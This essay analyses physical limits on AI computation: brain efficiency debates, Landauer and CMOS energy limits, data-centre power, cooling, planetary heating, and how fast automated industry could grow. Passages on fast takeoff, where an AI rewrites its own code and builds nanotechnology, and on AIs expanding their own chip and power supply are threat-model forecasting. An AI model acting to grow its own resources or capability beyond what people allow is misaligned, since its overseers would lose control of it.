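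Each extra bit of precision multiplies the number of carriers by four, so the result depends heavily on the assumption of eight bits. Five bits would take only about 1,000 carriers. Cannell accepts that most synapses are less precise than eight bits, but argues that the precise ones use most of the energy.

DaemonicSigil's main objection was that physics doesn't require multiplication to be done with analogue devices. Two 8-bit numbers contain 16 bits, so even a digital machine that erased both numbers afterwards would need less than 16 × 0.02 = 0.32 electronvolts, nearly 20,000 times less than Cannell's figure. If the brain's calculations need some randomness, a machine can get it from thermal motion and even gain a little energy.

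The figure of 0.32 electronvolts covers only the two inputs, so a machine could reach it only by computing reversibly, without erasing intermediate results. Cannell complained that the figure doesn't account for how engineers build multipliers. For a rough comparison, a textbook 8-bit multiplier has about 320 simple logic gates.

| Way of multiplying two 8-bit numbers | Energy |
|---|---|
| Reversible logic, then ideal erasure of both inputs | Under 0.32 eV |
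| 320 ordinary gates, each erasing one bit ideally | 6 eV |
| 320 ordinary gates, each losing 1 eV | 320 eV |
| Analogue device with 100,000 carriers | 6,000 eV |
| 320 transistor gates, each losing 6,000 kT | 50,000 eV |

The digital figures leave out wires and memory, which could add a lot of energy. Cannell expects each transistor to need about ten wire segments, and a gate contains several transistors. If each segment uses 1 electronvolt, a conventional digital multiplier could easily use more energy than his analogue one. His estimate is plausible for hardware that loses its whole bit energy at every step, but it is thousands of times above what thermodynamics requires.

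Yudkowsky thought the conclusion failed a basic sanity check. A signal crossing a synapse involves around 10,000 molecules of neurotransmitter and thousands of ions, all of which the cell must pump back irreversibly. In the comments on *$250 prize for checking Jake Cannell’s Brain Efficiency*, he asked how that could be within even a factor of 1,000 of the most efficient process possible. Cannell replied that a synapse also amplifies the signal, stores and reads its weight, and updates that weight as the brain learns. He added that the number of ions crossing the membrane matches his prediction of about 100,000 carriers.

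Even if that match is right, and synapses use about as many ions as an 8-bit analogue device would need, thinking may not need an 8-bit analogue device at every synapse. A commenter on *brain efficiency cannell prize contest award ceremony* made a related objection to Cannell's estimate that graphics chips perform about as many operations per second as the brain but use about 30 times the power. A chip that can do a million multiplications per second will multiply any million pairs of numbers it receives, but nobody can give the brain a list of numbers and get 10¹⁵ products back. The comparison is based on an estimate of the work needed to simulate synapses, which may be much more than the work needed to think.

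### What Cannell meant by a limit

Cannell replied that he had meant only conventional, irreversible computers, which people know how to build, and that he takes the brain to be one. He agreed that a reversible computer could be more energy-efficient than the brain, but doubted that anyone would make a practical one soon. He also argued that removing the wiring losses alone would not give a millionfold gain, because wiring accounts for about 90% of the energy, not 99.999%.

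He also argued that Yudkowsky must have meant conventional computers too, since Yudkowsky had blamed the brain's inefficiency on pumping ions, which would hardly matter in a comparison with superconducting or optical machines. But Yudkowsky's text mentions only "the thermodynamic limit for its temperature", which is not restricted to conventional hardware.

DaemonicSigil argued that the word "thermodynamic" made Cannell's claim sound much stronger than it was. A limit based on the second law would apply to every future inventor, including an AI, whereas Cannell's limit holds only if nobody finds a practical way to recover bit energy or send signals without loss. Cannell conceded that he should have written "limits for conventional computation". His revised claim is an engineering estimate for one class of device. It is compatible with Yudkowsky's figure of half a million, because he and Cannell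 measured the brain against different standards.

The prize contest ended in July 2023, with awards for DaemonicSigil, Byrnes and two other critics. The organiser, who judged the technical arguments as a layman, was very sympathetic to Cannell at first but became much more sceptical. He thought the tile model was probably invalid, but still found many of Cannell's points about design trade-offs sensible.

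### Would an efficient brain hold AI back?

Even if Cannell is right that conventional hardware can't do much better than the brain per joule, an AI could still use more joules. Our ancestors' food supply limited the brain's power, and childbirth limited its size. Commenters on *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom* pointed out that an AI could have a brain the size of a factory.

Byrnes considered a server that matched a human mind but used 1,000 times as much power as the brain. At 20 kilowatts and ten cents per kilowatt-hour, its electricity would cost $2 an hour, less than the minimum wage in many places. He expected the world to run out of chips long before it ran out of electricity. Cannell agreed that chips were the bottleneck at the time. He calculated that 5 terawatts, more than the world's supply by his figures, would run only 250 million such servers. Power would therefore limit a very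 large population of AIs, but a few thousand would need only the output of a small power station.

More power can also make a machine faster. Cannell estimates that a machine as efficient as the brain would use about 10 watts at the brain's top rate of 1,000 steps per second, and 10 kilowatts if it ran 1,000 times faster. He expects speed to be the largest advantage of digital minds, so even his model allows for machines that think much faster than people.

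Heat is a harder constraint on size. Cannell calculated that a brain a tenth as large in each dimension, using the same power, would reach about 1,180 K if it lost its heat by radiation. A critic objected that blood cools the brain and fans or liquids cool chips, so the radiation formula doesn't apply. Halving a machine's size in each dimension also halves the length of its wires and the heat they produce. Its surface shrinks to a quarter, but heat travels only half as far to reach the coolant, so the temperature might not change. Cannell doubted this, because a given flow of coolant can carry away only so much heat.

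A machine can also use a coolant colder than blood. Brain tissue is at most about 2.5 °C warmer than the blood that cools it, and liquid nitrogen could increase that difference almost a hundredfold. Colder coolant would help make a machine denser or faster, but it might not reduce total power, because refrigeration takes energy.

Better algorithms could matter more than more efficient hardware, since limits on the energy per operation don't determine how many operations a task needs. Cannell argues that evolution optimised the brain's learning methods over the same period as its hardware, so there is probably little left to gain there either, though he admits that this argument is "softer and less quantitative". One commenter noted that people differ far more in what they can do than in how much energy their brains use, which suggests that the arrangement of a brain matters a lot. Cannell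 attributed the differences to small variations in hardware that compound with different experiences.

In the essay where he gave his figure, Yudkowsky had also warned against drawing conclusions from the brain's energy use. He argued that nobody would predict that the first human-level AI must run on 20 watts, and that the brain's operation count is no better a guide to how much computing power such an AI will need.

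Cannell's argument is most relevant to a narrow scenario in which an AI rewrites its own code during training, becomes vastly more capable than people within hours or days on the same hardware, and then builds nanotechnology. He agreed with a commenter that he was mainly arguing against this scenario. A limit on conventional hardware would rule out a sudden millionfold gain from redesigning ordinary chips, but it would not stop a slower takeoff in which AIs build more chips and power stations. Critics said that would be dangerous enough.

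Energy use could also affect who can run advanced AI. One commenter on the contest hoped that if every superhuman AI needed at least 10 kilowatts, governments could prevent individuals from running one. Another replied that a single data-centre rack uses roughly 10 kilowatts, and that a powerful desktop computer already uses about 1 kilowatt.

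## How much computation energy and cooling permit

A computer needs energy, and nearly all of it becomes heat that must be removed. Neither requirement is a serious obstacle for a single machine that matches a person. But some forecasts involve billions of such machines, or factories that multiply until they cover much of the Earth, and at that scale energy supply and cooling could both set limits.

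### The energy of one operation

NVIDIA, the leading designer of AI chips, brought its Rubin processors into full production in 2026. It gives peak rates of arithmetic operations for a 100-megawatt site with 40,000 of them. Dividing the site's power by each rate gives the energy per operation, which the table also gives in units of kT at 300 K.

| Precision | Operations per second | Energy per operation | In units of kT |
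|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 1.6 × 10²⁰ | 6.3 × 10⁻¹³ J | 150 million |
| 8-bit | 7 × 10²⁰ | 1.4 × 10⁻¹³ J | 34 million |
| 4-bit | 1.4 × 10²¹ | 7.1 × 10⁻¹⁴ J | 17 million |

These energies cover the whole site, including cooling and networks. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* puts the AI chips' share of a data centre's power at about 40%. If that holds for Rubin, the chips use about 7 million kT per 4-bit operation. Real programs run below the peak rate, so they use more energy per operation.

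Much of the energy goes into moving data. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu's *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (2023) puts the energy needed to fetch one bit from main memory at about 5 × 10⁻¹² joules. That is 70 times the energy of a complete 4-bit operation at the Rubin site, so a chip can approach its peak rate only if it uses each number it fetches hundreds of times.

How far these energies exceed Landauer's minimum depends on how many bits an operation erases. Forethought estimates that an 8-bit operation erases ten. The operation takes in two 8-bit numbers and outputs one, which loses eight bits, and Forethought rounds up to allow for intermediate steps. By that count, Rubin's 8-bit operations use about 5 million times the minimum. Other ways of counting give very different answers for the 4-bit operations.

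| What the machine erases | Bits erased per 4-bit operation | Rubin's energy divided by the minimum |
|---|---|---|
| One bit at each of 3,000 transistor switches | 3,000 | 8,300 |
| One bit at each of 30 transistor switches | 30 | 830,000 |
| Two inputs, replaced by one output | 4 | 6 million |
| Only the inputs of a whole matrix multiplication | 0.004 | 6 billion |

The last row assumes reversible logic. Multiplying two matrices of 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns takes about 2 billion operations, but the matrices contain only 8 million bits in total. A machine that undid its intermediate steps would have only those bits to erase. The distance to Landauer's limit therefore depends partly on circuit design, and a better design can increase it by erasing fewer bits.

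### How far ordinary chips can improve

Ho and colleagues estimated the limit for CMOS, the transistor technology in nearly all computer chips. They assumed that a chip loses the energy stored in its transistors and wires each time it switches them, as today's chips do. The energy per 4-bit operation is then

E = Q_S × N_T + C_L × L × N × V².

The first term is for transistors, with Q_S the energy lost per switch and N_T the number of switches. The second is for wires, with C_L the capacitance per metre, L the average length of a wire, N the number of wires charged and V the voltage. The equation has no leakage term because newer transistor designs have made leakage small.

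Nobody knows how far engineers can push each of these quantities, so Ho and colleagues gave each one a range:

- They put the energy per switch between 3 × 10⁻²⁰ and 10⁻¹⁸ joules, or about 7 to 240 kT.
- A 4-bit multiplier needs about 300 transistors, of which roughly a tenth switch at any one time. That gives a minimum of 30 switches per operation, and they allowed up to 3,000 for control circuits and other overheads.
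- For the voltage they took 0.1 to 0.6 volts. Transistors can in theory switch at 0.036 volts, but Ho and colleagues thought that the necessary error correction would cancel the savings.
- Wires could be 12.5 to 190 nanometres long on average, with a capacitance between a tenth of today's value and today's value.

The ranges for the wires alone, multiplied together, span a factor of more than 500,000. Ho and colleagues repeatedly drew random values from all the ranges and calculated the resulting efficiency. The typical result was 4.7 × 10¹⁵ operations per joule, or about 51,000 kT per operation, with a standard deviation of a factor of five in either direction. This is about 207 times the efficiency of the H100, NVIDIA's leading data-centre chip in 2023.

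Rubin already achieves part of that possible improvement. If its processors draw 40% of the site's power, they do about 3.5 × 10¹³ 4-bit operations per joule, which leaves room for a further improvement of about 130 times, or roughly 27 to 670 times within one standard deviation. According to Epoch AI, the energy efficiency of AI hardware improves by about 40% a year. At that rate, chips would reach the central estimate in about 15 years, and a 5-million-fold gain would take about 46 years.

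This is an engineering estimate for one class of device. It excludes reversible logic, optical links, analogue computing and chips that compute inside their memory. Its main consequence is economic. An H100 cost about $30,000 in 2023, and five years of electricity for it cost about $3,000. If chips became much cheaper but electricity did not, electricity would be the larger expense. Under the central estimate, a dollar of electricity at ten cents per kilowatt-hour could power at most about 1.7 × 10²³ 4-bit operations.

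### All the world's data centres

The International Energy Agency estimates that data centres used about 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025. Its World Energy Outlook of November 2026 projects about 1,000 terawatt-hours a year by 2030, an average of 114 gigawatts. The table shows how much computing that power, and two much larger supplies, would support if all of it went to AI.

| Power | 4-bit operations per second at Rubin's efficiency | At the central CMOS limit | Bit erasures per second at Landauer's minimum, 300 K |
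|---|---|---|---|
| 114 GW, projected for data centres in 2030 | 1.6 × 10²⁴ | 5.4 × 10²⁶ | 4 × 10³¹ |
| 1.2 × 10¹⁵ W, 1% of the sunlight Earth absorbs | 1.7 × 10²⁸ | 5.7 × 10³⁰ | 4 × 10³⁵ |
| 3.8 × 10²⁶ W, the sun's whole output | 5 × 10³⁹ | 1.8 × 10⁴² | 1.3 × 10⁴⁷ |

If 10¹⁵ operations per second is enough to match a human brain, which is disputed, the first entry corresponds to 1.6 billion brains. A large population of AIs could therefore run on current chips, given many more of them and the electricity to power them.

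Supply is the nearest limit on that growth. Epoch AI estimates that AI data centres had a capacity of about 30 gigawatts at the end of 2025, and the power of the largest site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year. With efficiency improving 1.4-fold, that implies about 1.9 times as much power each year. Growing at that rate from 30 gigawatts, AI data centres would use all the electricity the world now generates, about 3.5 terawatts, in less than eight years. The International Energy Agency expects much slower growth because of delays in connecting sites to the grid and shortages of memory, chip packaging and power equipment.

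### Getting heat out of a chip

An H100 gives off up to 700 watts from 814 square millimetres of silicon. That is 86 watts per square centimetre, more than 800 times the intensity of full sunlight at the ground. To radiate that much from one face, the chip would have to reach nearly 2,000 K, so a liquid or moving air has to carry the heat away.

Silicon conducts heat well enough that the temperature drops by only about 5 K across a chip of normal thickness. Getting the heat from the chip into the coolant is harder. In 1981 David Tuckerman and Fabian Pease of Stanford University pumped water through microscopic channels in silicon and removed 790 watts per square centimetre, about nine times what an H100 produces over the same area.

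Stacking chips makes cooling harder, because heat grows with volume but leaves through the surface. Ten stacked H100s would send 860 watts through each square centimetre if all the heat left through one face. Engineers can run coolant between the layers or spread the chips out, but both increase the distance signals have to travel. Ho and colleagues point out that light travels only 16 centimetres in one tick of the H100's clock. Cooling therefore limits how compact a fast machine can be, which matters for calculations whose parts constantly exchange data. A company can still always increase its total computing by building another site.

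Removing heat from a whole site is routine. A flow of about 2.4 tonnes of water per second, warming by 10 K, can carry away 100 megawatts, and the same water can recirculate. NVIDIA specifies an inlet temperature of 45 °C for Rubin. Outdoor air is cooler than that almost everywhere, so a site can release most of its heat without refrigeration.

### Warming the planet

The Earth can lose heat to space only by radiation. It absorbs about 1.2 × 10¹⁷ watts of sunlight and radiates the same amount, as a perfect radiator would at 255 K. Radiated power is proportional to the fourth power of temperature, so for a small amount of extra heat,

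ΔT ≈ (T/4) × (ΔP/P).

Waste heat equal to 1% of absorbed sunlight would therefore warm the planet by about 0.25% of 255 K, or 0.6 K, before feedbacks, which would increase the warming. The extra heat would be 2.4 watts per square metre, roughly 60% of the heating effect of doubling the carbon dioxide in the air. If a doubling eventually warms the planet by 3 K, the waste heat would warm it by nearly 2 K.

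That 1% is about 1,200 terawatts, which is 60 times humanity's present energy use and 10,000 times the 114 gigawatts that data centres are projected to use in 2030. Those 114 gigawatts would warm the planet by less than a ten-thousandth of a degree before climate feedbacks. The world's energy use would reach 1,200 terawatts in six years if it doubled every year, or in about two centuries if it grew by 2% a year.

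Physical law determines how much a given amount of added heat raises the temperature, but people choose how much warming to accept. The amount of heat added also depends on the energy source. Nuclear power, fossil fuels and power beamed from space all add heat. Solar panels on the ground mostly collect sunlight that would have warmed the ground anyway, so they add heat only where they are darker than the surface they cover.

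### Limits from quantum mechanics

Quantum mechanics also limits how fast a machine can compute with a given amount of energy. Norman Margolus and Lev Levitin proved in 1998 that a system with average energy E above its lowest level takes a time of at least h/4E to change into a state fully distinguishable from its starting state, where h is Planck's constant. One joule therefore allows at most 6 × 10³³ such changes per second.

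In 2000 the physicist Seth Lloyd calculated that a kilogram of matter could perform at most 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations per second if its entire mass served as energy for computing. Such a machine would be hotter than half a billion kelvins if it filled one litre.

Present machines run far below these physical limits because heat and reliability constrain chip speeds first. The theorem would allow a small transistor gate that stores 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁷ joules to switch 1.5 × 10¹⁷ times a second, tens of millions of times faster than chips run. Even a bit with an energy of kT ln 2 could switch 17 trillion times a second. The theorem limits speed according to the energy a machine contains, which the machine need not use up.

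### A claimed energy limit on superintelligence

Stiefel and Coggan (2023), in *A Hard Energy Use Limit of Artificial Superintelligence*, argue that energy makes a machine far more intelligent than people very unlikely with present computers. Their "Erasi equation", short for Energy Requirement for Artificial SuperIntelligence, is

E_ASI = E_brain × f × G × s.

E_brain is the brain's power, 12 watts. The factor f is how much more energy a computer needs than a brain for the same work, which the paper puts at 2.7 × 10¹⁴. G is the number of people the machine has to match. The paper uses 8 million, assuming that 1% of humanity spends a tenth of its time planning and coordinating. The last factor, s, is how far the machine has to surpass those people. The paper uses 3 because a human brain is about three times the size of a chimpanzee's.

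The product is 7.8 × 10²² watts, over 600,000 times the sunlight the Earth absorbs. In a more optimistic case, the machine has to surpass only one person and f is a thousand times smaller. It then needs 10¹³ watts, about eight times the generating capacity of the United States.

The result depends almost entirely on f, which comes from the Blue Brain Project's detailed simulation of mouse brain tissue. Simulating one second of activity in 10 million neurons took 270 kilowatts for more than eight hours. Stiefel and Coggan scaled this power up to 2.7 gigawatts for the 10¹¹ neurons of a human brain. They then multiplied it by how many times slower than real time the simulation ran, to find the power needed to run in real time.

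Stiefel and Coggan's calculation contains two mistakes. They use a slowdown of 3 × 10⁵, but eight hours is about 3 × 10⁴ seconds. They also give the ratio of 2.7 gigawatts to the brain's 12 watts as 9 × 10⁸, but it is about 2.3 × 10⁸. Correcting both mistakes while keeping their assumptions lowers the optimistic estimate to about 230 gigawatts, roughly a fifth of US generating capacity. The pessimistic estimate is still far beyond reach, at about 2 × 10²¹ watts.

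A more basic problem is that simulating a brain's chemistry and electricity in detail is a very inefficient way to think. Stiefel and Coggan anticipate this objection and reply that a machine would have to do as much computation in some form, and that simple artificial neurons "will certainly not suffice". They also reject success in limited areas, such as writing text, as evidence of human-level intelligence. But they don't show that human abilities depend on all the detail in a cell.

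We can estimate f for particular tasks from what AI systems cost to run. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) report that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna scored 75% on a test of PhD-level science at $0.0004 per question. At ten cents per kilowatt-hour, $0.0004 buys 14,000 joules of electricity. A person's brain would use 36,000 joules in half an hour of thinking about a question. Unless OpenAI charges less than its electricity costs, f for this test is below 1. Answering exam questions is much narrower than everything a superintelligence might do, but the result shows that f depends on the method and the task and is not a property of silicon, so the "hard limit" is an engineering estimate for one way of imitating a brain.

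### More capability from each joule

The price of a given level of AI performance has been falling much faster than chips have been improving. Roodman and Bye tracked the lowest cost of reaching fixed scores on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games. It fell by about 47% per quarter, or 13-fold per year. On the science test, a 75% score initially cost 30 cents a question with OpenAI's o3, and that cost fell 725-fold in under 18 months.

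The price of a given level of performance falls fastest when that level is new, at about 75-fold per year. Two years later, it falls 4.7-fold per year. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can briefly charge extra for a new ability before competitors catch up.

Part of the fall in prices therefore reflects profit margins, and a reader of their article pointed out that investors may be subsidising prices. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found a slower decline of 5- to 10-fold per year and attributed about 3-fold per year to better algorithms. For models small enough to run on a user's computer, *Intelligence per watt* reports that performance per unit of power rose 5.3-fold between 2023 and 2025. Better models contributed a factor of 3.1 and better chips a factor of 1.7.

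Software appears to have contributed more than hardware by all of these figures. At 3-fold per year, better algorithms would deliver a 130-fold gain in less than five years, while better chips would take about 15 years. A limit on operations per joule therefore doesn't by itself limit capability per joule.

Forethought guesses that software could eventually make training about 10¹² times more efficient. It starts from an estimate that a person learns using about 10²⁴ operations in a lifetime, and assumes that training a future model, GPT-6, would take 10²⁹. If each operation is equally useful, that suggests room for a 10⁵-fold improvement. Better data and better learning methods than the brain's might add another factor of 10⁴ to 10¹⁰. None of these numbers comes from physics, and the last is largely a judgement about how badly people learn. The estimate is a reason not to treat the CMOS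 limit as a ceiling on AI, but it doesn't establish where the ceiling is.

### How fast the supply could grow

If AI could run factories without human workers, it might expand its own supply of chips and power. *The Industrial Explosion* (Davidson and Hadshar, 2025), a rough research note for Forethought, describes three stages of industrial expansion. AI first directs human workers, which raises output perhaps tenfold. Robots then build more robots, at first doubling their number in about a year. In the last stage, very small machines do most of the building.

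Davidson and Hadshar use animal reproduction to estimate the maximum speed at which robots could double their numbers. Fruit flies can double theirs in days and rats in about six weeks. Davidson and Hadshar also extrapolate from how costs fall as industries grow, but the most aggressive version implies that robots could double in less than a second, so this method is a poor guide to what is physically possible.

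*The AI industrial explosion part 4* takes a more physical approach, based on energy payback time. This is how long a power system takes to produce the energy needed to build it. An economy that depends on the system cannot grow at a rate faster than

1/(energy payback time).

Present solar technology takes about 1.6 years to generate the energy used to build it, counting the whole supply chain, so energy supply could double no faster than about every 13 months. The essay then describes a system designed for fast growth, with thin plastic-film panels that lie on the ground and last only a year, and iron-air batteries for the night. With 1,000 kilometres of power lines, this system would take about 10 days to generate the energy used to build it.

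Apart from the limit on erasing bits, the second law sets a minimum amount of free energy for turning ore into metal, or air and water into plastic. If every material took only that minimum, the payback time would be about 3 days. Steel and aluminium plants that follow the best current practice already use no more than about twice their minimums, so metal production has much less room for improvement than computing. When the energy to build the factories and the delays in making everything are included, the shortest doubling times for the various designs range from about 9 to 23 days.

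Nobody has built such a system, and the design relies on solar cells that are not yet in large-scale production. *The AI industrial explosion part 2* finds that energy production could double within about four years of full automation but not within the first two, because the economy first has to build more of the industries that make machines. Forethought's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* gives the series' main result as a doubling roughly every year. The supply of machinery sets that limit, and physics would allow much faster growth.

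Exponential growth on Earth would soon run out of land. By the figures in part 4, covering all land with these panels would supply about 6 × 10¹⁵ watts, some 1,700 times the world's present electricity supply. Reaching that level would take fewer than 11 doublings, or about 11 years at one doubling a year and six months at one every 16 days. Materials could run short earlier. This panel design would exhaust known reserves of iodine and caesium at around 10¹⁴ watts, though seawater contains more iodine and other solar cells might not need caesium.

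This maximum is lower than Forethought's estimate that solar power on Earth could raise energy capture 3,000-fold. Even if that estimate applies only to electricity, it implies about 10¹⁶ watts, so some of the panels would have to be at sea or be more efficient. Davidson and Hadshar also assume 10¹⁶ watts, or 5% of the sunlight reaching the Earth, for a population of 100 trillion robots. Heat would be a concern at this scale even with solar power. If panels covered all the land and reflected ten percentage points less sunlight than the ground does now, the Earth would absorb up to 3 × 10¹⁵ watts more heat, enough to warm it by about 1.6 K before feedbacks.

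Beyond that, growth would have to move into space, where Forethought thinks it could continue by another factor of a billion. Machines there could lose heat only by radiation. To radiate the sun's whole output at 300 K, they would need a surface as large as a sphere with a radius 1.7 times the Earth's distance from the sun. Running at 150 K would double the bits they could erase per joule, but the surface would have to be 16 times as large.
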